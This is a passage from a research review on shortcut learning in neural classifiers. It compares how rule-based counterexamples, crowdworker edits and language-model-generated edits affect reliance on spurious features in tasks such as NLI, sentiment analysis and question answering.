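*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) later measured the same four features with a similar network. Both studies used 200,000 training sequences, whose labels would take 200,000 bits to encode without a model.

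| Intended feature | Bits, Jha and colleagues | Bits, Lovering and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| A 1 occurs somewhere | 280 | 290 |
| The sequence begins with a duplicate | 80,000 | 176,000 |
| The first number equals the last | 120,000 | 398,000 |
| An adjacent duplicate occurs somewhere | 250,000 | 242,000 |

Lovering and colleagues explain that some code lengths exceed 200,000 bits because a model trained on the small early blocks overfits them and then predicts worse than chance on the next block. Every feature was still learnable, since the networks Jha and colleagues trained to detect each one directly had a final error below 7.5 per cent.

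The two studies differ on which feature is hardest, and the description length for comparing the first and last numbers more than tripled from one to the other. Description length therefore measures how hard a feature is for a particular network and training procedure. In both studies, however, the description length for detecting a 1 is hundreds of times smaller than for any of the other three features, and about the same as for detecting the shortcut.

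### Each kind mostly helps with its own kind

Jha and colleagues fitted a regression to the results of all their models. It relates accuracy on each type of test sequence to the logarithm of the number of added examples, controlling for the training set's size and label balance. A coefficient near zero means no relationship between accuracy and the number of added examples.

| Added examples | Accuracy on shortcut-only | Accuracy on feature-only | Accuracy on both | Accuracy on neither |
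|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortcut-only | 0.37 | 0.03 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Feature-only | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.72 |

All of these coefficients except 0.03 are statistically significant. Adding shortcut-only examples improved accuracy on shortcut-only sequences but, on average, did not measurably change accuracy on feature-only ones.

The average combines tasks with different results. For the easier intended features, shortcut-only examples also improved feature-only accuracy, although they improved shortcut-only accuracy three to five times as much. They did not improve feature-only accuracy when the intended feature was an adjacent duplicate. In that task, even 100,000 shortcut-only sequences, equal to the number with both features, mostly taught the networks to ignore the 2 without teaching them to use the duplicate. The exceptions were training sets that also had a very large number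 of feature-only examples.

### How a network trades one rule for another

The negative coefficients show that counterexamples can make a network worse on sequences it used to label correctly. Jha and colleagues explain this by comparing the networks' errors with those that simple rules would produce:

| Rule | Both | Neither | Shortcut-only | Feature-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 if there is a 2, otherwise 0 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
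| Always predict 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Always predict 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Predict 1 only if there is a 2 and the intended feature | right | right | right | wrong |
| Predict 1 if the intended feature is present, otherwise 0 | right | right | right | right |

Without counterexamples, the networks behaved according to the first rule. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 feature-only sequences, or 1 per cent of the training data, accuracy rose on feature-only sequences and those with both features. It stayed flat or fell on the other two types, as it would if the networks were shifting towards always predicting 1. With more examples, accuracy began to rise on all four types.

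The difference between these two phases matters because a network that detects only the 2 cannot distinguish a sequence with both features from a shortcut-only one. It predicts 1 equally often for both types, but that label is correct for only one of them, so its accuracies on the two must add up to 100 per cent. If both accuracies rise together, the network must be using something besides the 2.

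Adding shortcut-only sequences produced a similar but noisier pattern, and performance fell on sequences that had both features. BERT seems to show the same kind of trade-off, since it lost accuracy on the aligned subset after training on swapped sentences.

This account cannot be the whole explanation, though. Training to reduce average error should not make a network always predict 1, because that would correct at most 2,000 feature-only sequences in the training data and misclassify 100,000 sequences with neither feature. Jha and colleagues suggest that, at around this level, the networks learn other features that work in training but fail in the test, such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers. A network could then fit the added examples well and still do worse on new ones.

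Jha and colleagues also tried different network sizes, sequence lengths, vocabulary sizes and a form of regularisation on the adjacent-duplicate task. They found that the trends persisted, but they ran each variation only once.

### What shortcut-only examples cannot teach

In the two tasks where the intended feature was an adjacent duplicate or a matching first and last number, networks given enough shortcut-only examples could reach perfect accuracy on every type except feature-only. The fourth rule in the table, which requires both a 2 and the intended feature, produces this result. If the training data contain no feature-only examples, this rule labels every training example correctly, no matter how many shortcut-only examples are added.

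Jha and colleagues found this limit for adjacent duplicates. When the training set had 0 or 10 feature-only examples, adding up to 100,000 shortcut-only examples did not affect accuracy on feature-only sequences. Likewise, feature-only examples did not improve shortcut-only accuracy when the training set had almost no shortcut-only examples. When feature-only examples made up about 1 per cent of the data, adding shortcut-only examples could lower accuracy.

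Jha and colleagues state this limit generally, but Lovering and colleagues found an exception. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, their network made no errors on any of the four types after training on 200 shortcut-only examples and no feature-only ones. A rule requiring both a 1 and a 2 would have fitted the data equally well. The network presumably learned the intended rule because checking for a 1 alone is easier.

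The limit may also explain why Min and colleagues needed only a few hundred swaps. Only about 2,000 of MNLI's roughly 130,000 entailed pairs have full word overlap, so if BERT had learned to require such overlap for entailment, it would have gotten most of the entailed pairs wrong. In this sense, MNLI already had plenty of feature-only examples. The comparison is loose because a model may solve many of those examples without working out who did what to whom. But the same swaps would probably help much less with a dataset whose entailed pairs nearly all have high overlap.

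### Harder features need more counterexamples

Lovering and colleagues tested how the number of counterexamples needed depends on the difficulty of the intended rule. They kept the number task's training set at 200,000 sequences and replaced between 0.1 and 50 per cent of them with shortcut-only examples. Replacing 0.1 per cent was enough for the network to learn to detect a 1, but it failed to learn whether the first and last numbers matched even when a large part of the data contradicted the shortcut. This agrees with Jha and colleagues, although the two studies rank the hardest features differently.

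Lovering and colleagues then built 20 tasks in which pretrained language models had to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. One task concerned the word "ever", which generally needs a negation or similar expression in the right position. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, because "not" is inside the clause "who was not wrong". The shortcut was a negation word anywhere in the sentence, so the second sentence is a shortcut-only example.

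For each task, they divided the description length of the shortcut by that of the intended feature. A higher ratio means the intended feature is easier to detect relative to the shortcut. They also recorded the lowest share of counterexamples, which contain only the shortcut, at which the model's test score exceeded 0.99. The rank correlation between the ratio and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so all three models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was relatively easy to detect. When it was easier to detect than the shortcut, T5 learned the correct rule without counterexamples.

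Pretraining can change this ratio, which fits the idea that BERT already represents much of the grammar it fails to use in NLI. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found related evidence by fine-tuning RoBERTa models on sentences that fit a surface rule and a grammatical rule equally well. The models could learn to prefer the grammatical rule through pretraining, but only with a lot of text.

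These correlations do not establish that making a feature easier to detect would reduce the number of counterexamples needed, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. Their language test sets also contained no feature-only sentences, which were often difficult to generate, so a model using the combined rule could score perfectly. Such a model would reject "Few students ever resigned", which is grammatical but contains neither "no" nor "not".

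### A different answer from question answering

An easily detected shortcut lowers Lovering and colleagues' ratio, so it should take more counterexamples to overcome. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, report the opposite. For each of five shortcuts, they fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 questions from SQuAD or 4,000 from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. They varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 100 per cent to find the share at which the model scored equally well on the aligned and conflict subsets.

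| Shortcut | Dataset | Share of counterexamples at which scores were equal |
|---|---|---:|
| The answer is in the first sentence | SQuAD | 70% |
| A telltale word ("and") appears in an option | RACE | 80% |
| The correct option has the most word overlap | RACE | 90% |
| The answer is in the sentence most like the question | SQuAD | almost never equal |
| Only one name or other entity is of the right type | SQuAD | almost never equal |

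On both datasets, the shortcuts BERT learned more easily needed a smaller share of counterexamples. On RACE, the description length was about 500 bits for examples that only the telltale word could solve and 4,200 bits for those that only word overlap could solve. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the share of counterexamples is not enough to remove the shortcuts that are harder to learn.

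The studies contradict each other partly because they measured different things. Lovering and colleagues tested for nearly perfect accuracy, while Shinoda and colleagues tested for equal accuracy across subsets, which a model can also reach by getting worse on the aligned subset. Aligned scores did fall when the shares rose above those in the table, much as they do when a network replaces one shortcut rule with another.

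The question-answering subsets may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. In the conflict subset for answer types, every paragraph contains at least two entities of the same type as the answer, so even a model that understands the question has more candidates to choose between and could score lower without using the shortcut. The two "almost never equal" results are therefore weak evidence that BERT was still relying on those shortcuts.

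An even split is also the wrong baseline for the shares in the table, because RACE questions have four options. A rule that picks the option with the most overlap is uninformative if it is right a quarter of the time, so the neutral share of counterexamples is 75 per cent, and 90 per cent is less extreme than it sounds. The number tasks give clearer evidence about difficulty, because their four test types differ only in the two features under study. But Jha and colleagues used the same shortcut throughout, so their results cannot show whether easier shortcuts need more counterexamples.

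### When balanced data work worst

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a task where the larger networks did worst when the shortcut did not predict the label, although such a dataset is often said to be safe. They trained small transformers on sequences of five numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Each training set had 16,384 sequences. A run counted as successful if the network labelled all 2,048 conflict sequences correctly at any of the regular checks during training.

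| Counterexamples in the training set | Successful runs, smallest network (one layer) | Successful runs, largest network (two layers) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 30% | 7% | 43% |
| 10% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang propose that once the larger network has learned the shortcut, the counterexamples dominate its training, and that the network has enough capacity to reorganise around the true rule. At the end of training with 10 per cent counterexamples, the counterexamples' pull in the largest network was on average about 17 times that of the aligned examples. The ratio was about 9 in the smallest network, which never succeeded, so a strong pull was not sufficient. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their analysis of the networks' internal changes is correlational.

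The failures at 50 per cent probably occurred because the network had not learned to calculate whether a sum is odd or even, which is difficult for neural networks. Reliance on the shortcut is an unlikely cause, since the shortcut does not predict the label at that share. At lower shares, a partly reliable shortcut may have helped the network start learning. The result suggests that an even balance should not be a goal in itself, but it does not show that adding counterexamples to an ordinary dataset would do harm. At 10 per cent, the lowest share tested on this task, 21 of 30 runs of the largest network succeeded with a stronger penalty on large weights, but 15 of those later lost the correct rule.

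### Number or proportion

Jha and colleagues always started with 200,000 examples, so they could not tell whether the losses at low levels depended on having fewer than 2,000 counterexamples or on having a proportion below about 1 per cent. Lovering and colleagues' number task has the same limitation. Their language tasks started with only 2,000 sentences, so 1 per cent was about 20 examples, but the models and features also differed, which confounds the comparison.

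An experiment with unlimited data comes closer to separating the two. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used sequences of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label was the product of the values at ten chosen positions, and the shortcut was the product of the values at four others. They set the share of examples on which the label and the shortcut agreed, and generated new sequences for every training step.

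The time needed to learn the intended feature stayed about the same until this share passed a threshold, then rose steeply. With a steady supply of new counterexamples, the network eventually learned the intended rule perfectly, even when the shortcut was right on 99 per cent of examples. When Qiu and colleagues limited the amount of data, slower learning led to worse final performance. The shortcut could wrongly indicate either label, so their counterexamples included both kinds and the combined rule could not fit the data.

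*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used the same kind of task to compare two common procedures for updating a network's weights, Adam and stochastic gradient descent. The network trained with Adam learned the intended feature better and relied less on the shortcut. The number of counterexamples needed may therefore depend on the training procedure.

### Planted shortcuts in real data

Researchers can keep some of this control by planting a shortcut in real text or images. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes film reviews in which a particular actor's name signalled a positive or negative review. In one setting, each name appeared in 0.1 per cent of the training reviews, or about 240. Even when 20 per cent of the reviews with that name (about 48) had the opposite label, the shortcut lowered accuracy on conflict reviews by 4 per cent.

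A similar number of examples had a larger but still incomplete effect in *Stable but Wrong* (2026), where an image classifier had learned to rely on a small planted patch. Adding or removing the patch changed 33.5 per cent of its predictions on test images, compared with 1.2 per cent for a classifier trained on clean images. An update with 50 relevant counterexamples reduced this to about 10 per cent. An update with matched images that lacked the patch produced a reduction 14.6 percentage points smaller, so extra training on ordinary images explains only part of the improvement, and the rest came from the content of the counterexamples.

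In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), worst-group accuracy also rose as the share of counterexamples in three image datasets increased from 10 to 40 per cent of the training set. But both minority groups grew together in that experiment, whereas augmentation with templates often supplies only one kind of counterexample.

Most of these experiments also manipulate one known shortcut at a time. When Shinoda and colleagues trained models on questions that several shortcuts could solve, the models learned a mixture of them and relied on some more than others. Adding counterexamples to one shortcut may therefore leave the others available, which a task with a single shortcut cannot show.

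## Examples edited by people to change the correct answer

Rule-based counterexamples work only against shortcuts that someone has already identified. When a person edits an example to change its correct answer, every word they leave unchanged appears with both labels, so these edits could also work against shortcuts nobody has noticed.

### How crowdworkers edited reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried this on two tasks. The first was sentiment analysis, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They sampled 2,500 IMDb reviews, leaving out the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable. They asked two workers to edit each review, reversing its opinion while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives, such as changing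 "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing". Others added sarcastic quotation marks or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers checked the edits by hand, rejected about 2 per cent, and kept one edited version of each review. The training set had 1,707 original reviews and 1,707 edited ones.

The second task was NLI, with pairs from SNLI. Workers changed the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise, which gave four edited versions of every pair. For a premise describing an older man with glasses, a worker changed the contradictory hypothesis "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", which follows from the premise. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9 per cent of the data. The training set had 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones, for a total of 8,330. Across both tasks,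 the work cost $10,778, at $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check.

The two workers who edited the same review often changed different parts of it. On average, their edits overlapped in only about a quarter of the places that either worker changed. The overlap was 42 per cent for the shortest reviews and 16 per cent for the longest. There are evidently several ways to reverse a review's opinion, and each edited copy contains only some of them.

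### Accuracy on original and edited examples

The first table gives accuracy on film reviews, in per cent, for a recurrent network and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Recurrent network, original | Recurrent network, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,707 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,707 original and 1,707 edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
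| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 edited | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The recurrent network did little better than guessing on edited reviews when trained only on original ones. BERT had less room to improve, but training it on a set in which half the reviews were edited, rather than on the same amount of original data, still raised its accuracy on edited reviews by 9 points and lowered its accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points. A simpler model that gives each word a weight associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones when trained on the original reviews. Editors had no reason to remove either word, so both stopped being predictive once the training set included the edited reviews.

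Edited test reviews are a weak test of transfer because the workers who wrote them followed the same instructions as those who wrote the training edits. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77 per cent of the time, so the editing left recognisable traces. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also tested the models on text from other sources. Training with the edits, rather than on the same number of original reviews, raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 on tweets and from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp reviews of businesses.

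For NLI, BERT's accuracy was as follows.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,666 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,330 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 1,666 original and 6,664 edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on the edits helped most on pairs with edited premises, where the same hypothesis occurs with different labels and so does not indicate the label by itself. The edits also made the hypothesis less useful as a shortcut in training. A recurrent network given only the hypotheses scored 60 per cent on SNLI after training on 8,330 original pairs, but 44 per cent after training on the partly edited set of the same size. Always choosing the most common label would score 35 per cent. On edited hypotheses, however, training on all of SNLI worked better than training on the edits,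 so a large amount of ordinary data could make up for the lack of edited examples there.

### Why edits should remove a shortcut

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered a causal explanation. In their simplest model, a hidden factor z influences both the intended feature x₁ and the shortcut x₂, but only x₁ affects the label y:

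x₁ = bz + noise

x₂ = cz + noise

y = ax₁ + noise

If x₁ is known exactly, linear regression gives x₂ a weight of zero, because x₂ adds no information about y. If x₁ is measured with an error of variance σₑ², the weight on x₂ becomes

abcσₑ²σ_z² / D

where σ_z² is the variance of z and D is positive. The shortcut is now useful because it contains information about z, and so about the part of x₁ that the error hides. Kaushik and colleagues compare this error to the imperfect representations that a neural network learns from limited data.

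An editor who directly changes x₁ cuts its link to z. This amounts to setting b to zero in the formula, so the weight on the shortcut is zero even when the measurement error remains. The argument also works if the label influences the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the wording. The editor then writes the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion.

To test whether the edited words behave like x₁, Kaushik and colleagues replaced either the edited or the unedited words in the training reviews with random words, in separate runs. Replacing all the edited words lowered BERT's accuracy by 18.4 points on IMDb and 31.4 points on Yelp, while replacing all the unedited words lowered it by 16.1 and 13.6 points. The edited words were therefore especially important on reviews from another site, as the theory predicts. The theory also suggests that removing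 the unedited words could improve accuracy on other sites. On Yelp, this improved a simple linear classifier's accuracy by 1.5 points but did not improve BERT's, so the unedited words must have contained something that BERT could use on other sites.

That is a problem for the explanation, because the causal model has only one intended feature, so an editor who changes it has changed everything that should affect the label. Real sentences usually contain several features that should affect the label, and the instruction to edit as little as possible discourages workers from changing them all.

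### Comparison with ordinary data of the same size

In their first study, Kaushik and colleagues tested the NLI models only on SNLI pairs and edited versions of them. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested on MNLI, whose premises come from ten sources instead of image captions. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,330 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of the same size drawn from ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,666 original pairs alone. Each round of training consisted of 20 runs with varied settings.

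Training on the edited set gave higher median accuracy on MNLI than training on the 1,666 original pairs, but no higher than training on samples of ordinary data as large as the edited set.

One reason may be that edited pairs repeat much of their source. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct four-word sequences in each training set and found 21,500 in the original pairs, 42,500 in the edited set and 60,200 in the ordinary sample of the same size. The edited set also had fewer distinct words than the ordinary sample, 4,800 compared with 6,200.

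Adding the edited pairs to the 1,666 original training pairs lowered accuracy on challenge examples with "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. On the conflict examples from HANS, accuracy was below 3 per cent whichever training set they used.

### Comparison at the same cost

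Edits could still be worthwhile if they cost less than new examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, examined this with BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs of text. Crowdworkers changed a few words in each question to reverse its answer, and kept editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer to the new question. They expanded about 4,000 questions into a set of 17,323, in clusters of similar questions.

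If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, a cluster of c questions costs

1 + (c − 1)r

When an edit costs 0.6 times as much as a new question (r = 0.6), a cluster of one original and three edits costs as much as 2.8 new questions. The budget for 1,500 separate questions therefore buys about 2,140 questions in clusters. At this price, training on the clusters raised accuracy by 9 per cent on a set of BoolQ questions that experts had edited, and by 4.5 per cent on questions from another dataset, MultiRC. When an edit cost as much as a new question, there was no clear gain.

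Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question. They did not know what the original BoolQ questions had cost, so they assumed $0.60, which made an edit one third the cost of an original question. The case for edits depends heavily on that guess. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, found that professional annotators took between three and four minutes to produce three NLI hypotheses, whether they began with empty boxes or edited a sentence already in them. In the pilot for the SNLI edits, workers took about four minutes to produce a single edited sentence. The workers and instructions differed, but these times give no reason to think that NLI edits are cheaper than new examples.

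The results from the complete BoolQ sets are more favourable, though uneven. The edited training set was about the same size as the original. RoBERTa scored 76.5 per cent on MultiRC after training on the edited set and 70.3 per cent after training on the original. On the expert edits, it scored 69.3 per cent with the edited set and 71.1 per cent with the original, so training on crowdworkers' edits did not improve accuracy on experts' edits. Training on both sets together gave 78.8 per cent on MultiRC and 76.4 per cent on the expert edits, but used about twice as much data. The MultiRC test had only 260 questions and the expert set 339, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

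Edits have also helped with other tasks. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) reports that models trained to recognise sentiment, sexism and hate speech were more accurate on data from other sources when part of their training data had been edited. For hate speech, a varied set of edits worked better than edits of one kind.

### What happens when edits miss some intended features

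Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that how varied the edits are explains much of this mixed record. In their example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it a contradiction, but so would changing "two" to "three". If the editor changes only the verb, "two" appears with both labels, just as an irrelevant word would, so training on this pair can teach a model to ignore the number.

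Joshi and He make this precise with a linear model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, two groups of intended features, x₁ and x₂, and a group of shortcut features, xₛ. For a given label, the averages of these groups are yμ₁, yμ₂ and yμₛ, with independent noise of variance 1. The squared length of each vector μ measures how strongly that group indicates the label. They set ‖μ₁‖² + ‖μ₂‖² = 1 and ‖μₛ‖² = 1, so the shortcut is as informative as all the intended features combined.

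With unlimited data, linear regression finds the weights w that satisfy

Cov(x, x)w = Cov(x, y)

If μ is the concatenation of μ₁, μ₂ and μₛ, then Cov(x, y) = μ and Cov(x, x) = I + μμᵀ. The solution is w = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²), which is μ/3 here. The model uses the shortcut exactly as much as the intended features, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

An ideal edit shifts the two groups of intended features by −2yμ₁ and −2yμ₂, which moves their averages to those of the opposite class, and leaves the shortcut unchanged. The product of label and shortcut averages μₛ in the original examples and −μₛ in the edited ones. These averages cancel in the combined data, as do the covariances between the shortcut and the intended features, so the regression gives the shortcut no weight.

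If the edit changes only x₁, the same cancellation removes x₂. Writing m for ‖μ₁‖², the strength of the edited features, the three solutions are:

| Training data | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on xₛ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original examples only | μ₁/3 | μ₂/3 | μₛ/3 |
| With edits to x₁ and x₂ | μ₁/2 | μ₂/2 | 0 |
| With edits to x₁ only | μ₁/(1 + m) | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is the robust solution, which a regression would also find if the shortcut did not exist. Joshi and He measure the error of each other solution as the average squared difference between its predictions and the robust ones, on test data where the shortcut is unrelated to the label. Without augmentation, the error is 1/6. For incomplete edits, they derive an error of 1/2 + m/(1 + m) − m, and conclude that augmentation does worse than no augmentation when m is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

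That figure appears to be too high. The proof sets the covariance between x₁ and x₂ in the test data to zero, but both depend on the label, so they are correlated under the stated assumptions. Including the correlation changes the error to 1/2 − m/(1 + m), which exceeds 1/6 when m is below 1/2. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but the condition is easier to meet, because edits do better than nothing once they cover more than half of the total strength of the intended features.

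The threshold also depends on the shortcut's strength, ‖μₛ‖². If this is s instead of 1, the corrected calculation gives a threshold of 1/(1 + s). When the shortcut is three times as strong as the intended features combined, edits need to cover only a quarter of the intended features' strength to be worthwhile. Incomplete edits are therefore most likely to do harm when the shortcut is weak.

### Training on one type of edit and testing on another

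To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the workers' edits to SNLI and BoolQ into six types: replacing single words, inserting words, deleting words, replacing whole phrases, changing number words and changing a negation. For each of the three most common types in SNLI, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and their 700 edited versions. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the training data in the columns and the type of edit in the test in the rows.

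| Test examples | Unedited pairs | Word replacements | Insertions | Phrase replacements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word replacements | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertions | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Number words | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deletions | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions produced the clearest trade-off. Compared with unedited data, it raised accuracy by more than 4 points on other insertions but lowered it by 7 points on word replacements and 14 on negation. It also helped with deletions, probably because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, giving higher accuracy than unedited data on word replacements, insertions and deletions. Joshi and He attribute this to phrase replacement being a broad category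 that can involve many of the smaller changes.

Some of these losses depend on which SNLI pairs were in the training set. When Joshi and He averaged over five different samples, training on word replacements did better than training on unedited pairs for all six types. Training on insertions did harm more consistently. It gave 71.1 per cent accuracy on word replacements, compared with 75.1 for unedited data, and 57.8 per cent on negation, compared with 66.8. The negation test has only 80 examples, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

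The harm also disappeared when edits made up a small part of the data. Joshi and He replaced 10 per cent of a 7,000-pair training set with edits of one type. Training on insertions gave 80.4 per cent accuracy on word replacements, compared with 79.9 without edits, and made no difference on negation. The other 90 per cent of the pairs presumably kept the unedited features useful. But the benefit was also smaller, and even accuracy on new insertions rose by less than one point.

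The results on BoolQ were similar but milder, with 683 edited questions in a training set of 9,427. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6 to 72.9 per cent but lowered it on word replacements from 65.8 to 63.2. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit, including phrase replacements, where it rose from 69.0 to 80.8 per cent. A narrow set of edits can therefore transfer well to other types, depending on the task and the type of edit used.

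### Edits that strengthen existing shortcuts

Editors' habits can also strengthen a shortcut that was already in the data. Like the workers who wrote MNLI, many editors seem to have made hypotheses false by adding a negation word. Contradiction was already the most common label among the original SNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and Joshi and He found that the edits made it even more common.

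They tested the effect on two sets of examples in which a negation word does not signal contradiction. On hypotheses with an added "and false is not true", RoBERTa scored 57.5 per cent after training on unedited pairs and 49.6 per cent after training on the same number of partly edited ones. On naturally occurring MNLI examples, it scored 63.3 and 55.7 per cent respectively. This supports the suspicion of Huang and colleagues, who had seen the same loss on hypotheses with the added phrase.

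The edits also strengthened the word-overlap shortcut. Among pairs where over 90 per cent of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, entailment was more common in the edited data than in the original. Models trained on either dataset scored below 10 per cent on the conflict subset of HANS. Min and colleagues had done far better on part of that subset with a few hundred examples made by swapping subject and object. The training sets differ too much for a direct comparison, but thousands of edits that targeted no particular shortcut were evidently not a substitute for a few hundred that targeted one.

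Editing can weaken a shortcut. Bowman and colleagues had annotators write all three hypotheses by editing copies of the premise, which largely removed the link between negation and contradiction without creating another strong shortcut. But the resulting data were no better than ordinary NLI data for preparing models for other language tasks.

### Why further edits add less

Joshi and He tested the variety and the number of edits separately. They first kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types, starting with insertions alone. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and training on all of them gave higher accuracy than training on unedited SNLI pairs. The number of original pairs stayed at 700, so the improvement came from the choice of edits. But variety may not account for all of it. Insertions had transferred worst in the earlier test and phrase replacements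 best, so swapping some insertions for phrase replacements would probably have helped anyway.

They then used all the types and increased the amount of data. The edited set gave higher accuracy on MNLI than unedited pairs only below about 2,000 examples. After that, its accuracy levelled off and the unedited data overtook it. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' result, which came from a comparison at 8,330 examples, well past that point.

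On BoolQ, the edited and unedited sets performed about equally at 1,000 examples, and further edits lowered performance on MultiRC. That drop is hard to reconcile with Khashabi and colleagues' finding that the complete edited set improved performance on MultiRC. Some of the disagreement may be because the two groups used different measures, F1 and accuracy, on a small and unbalanced test.

Joshi and He attribute the levelling off to the narrow range of the edits. Each new SNLI pair brings its own wording and intended features, whereas a new edit usually repeats a change that is already common in the data. Of the SNLI training examples they sorted by type, 84 per cent belong to the three most common types and only 3 per cent involve negation. Once a model handles word replacements confidently, another replacement has little influence on training. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented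 Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the same problem "myopia", in which models ignore the intended features that editors did not change.

This is the most plausible explanation, but Joshi and He inferred it from the accuracy curves and did not measure how the variety of edits changes as a dataset grows. Repeated source text could produce similar curves. The 8,330 pairs in the edited set come from only 1,666 originals, which limits their vocabulary and subject matter however varied the edits are. The experiment with a fixed 700 originals shows that the choice of edits also matters, but not how much of the levelling off that choice explains.

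Better pretraining may also reduce the benefit of edited examples. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 60.2 per cent after training on partly edited data and 59.7 per cent after training on unedited SNLI. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0 per cent with the partly edited data and 73.8 per cent with unedited SNLI. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from ordinary examples most of what it would learn from edited ones.

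Later work has tried to make edits more useful by changing how models train on them or who writes them. *PairCFR* (2024) trains on original and edited pairs with contrastive learning, which compares examples with one another as well as with their labels. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues had a language model make larger changes than crowdworkers usually do. Human edits are still useful for testing these methods. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends the human SNLI edits to other languages and uses them to evaluate models trained on machine-made edits.

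Researchers may sometimes be able to add variety without more editors. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected two edits of each film review and kept one at random, although the two usually changed different parts of the text. Keeping both edits, which were already paid for, would have covered more ways to reverse an opinion.

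## Examples written by language models, and whether natural wording matters

Crowdworkers' edits were expensive, and most of them repeated a few kinds of change. A language model can write far more edits, with more varied wording, but it often fails to make the change specified in the prompt, so most of the work is now checking examples rather than writing them.

### Generating, filtering and training

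In the usual procedure, a model generates many candidate edits, a filter discards the doubtful ones, and a smaller model trains on the rest. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used this procedure to edit premises from SNLI, choosing premise-hypothesis pairs that models find ambiguous. A parser divided each premise into phrases, and Chen and colleagues tried every phrase because they could not know in advance which one would change the label. Each time, GPT-3 received the premise with that phrase blanked out, the hypothesis and a new target label, and had to fill the blank to make the new label correct.

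A fixed rule, such as swapping subject and object, makes the same change every time. GPT-3 could change the premise in many ways, including lazy ones such as inserting "not". The first filter therefore removed edits that used common negation words to change the label, had too much word overlap with the hypothesis, or copied text from the prompt. The second filter was DeBERTa, a language model already trained on NLI. For an original premise P, an edited premise P′, a hypothesis H and a target label l′, it calculated

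Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H)

which is how much the edit raised the probability of the target label. Edits with a large increase passed.

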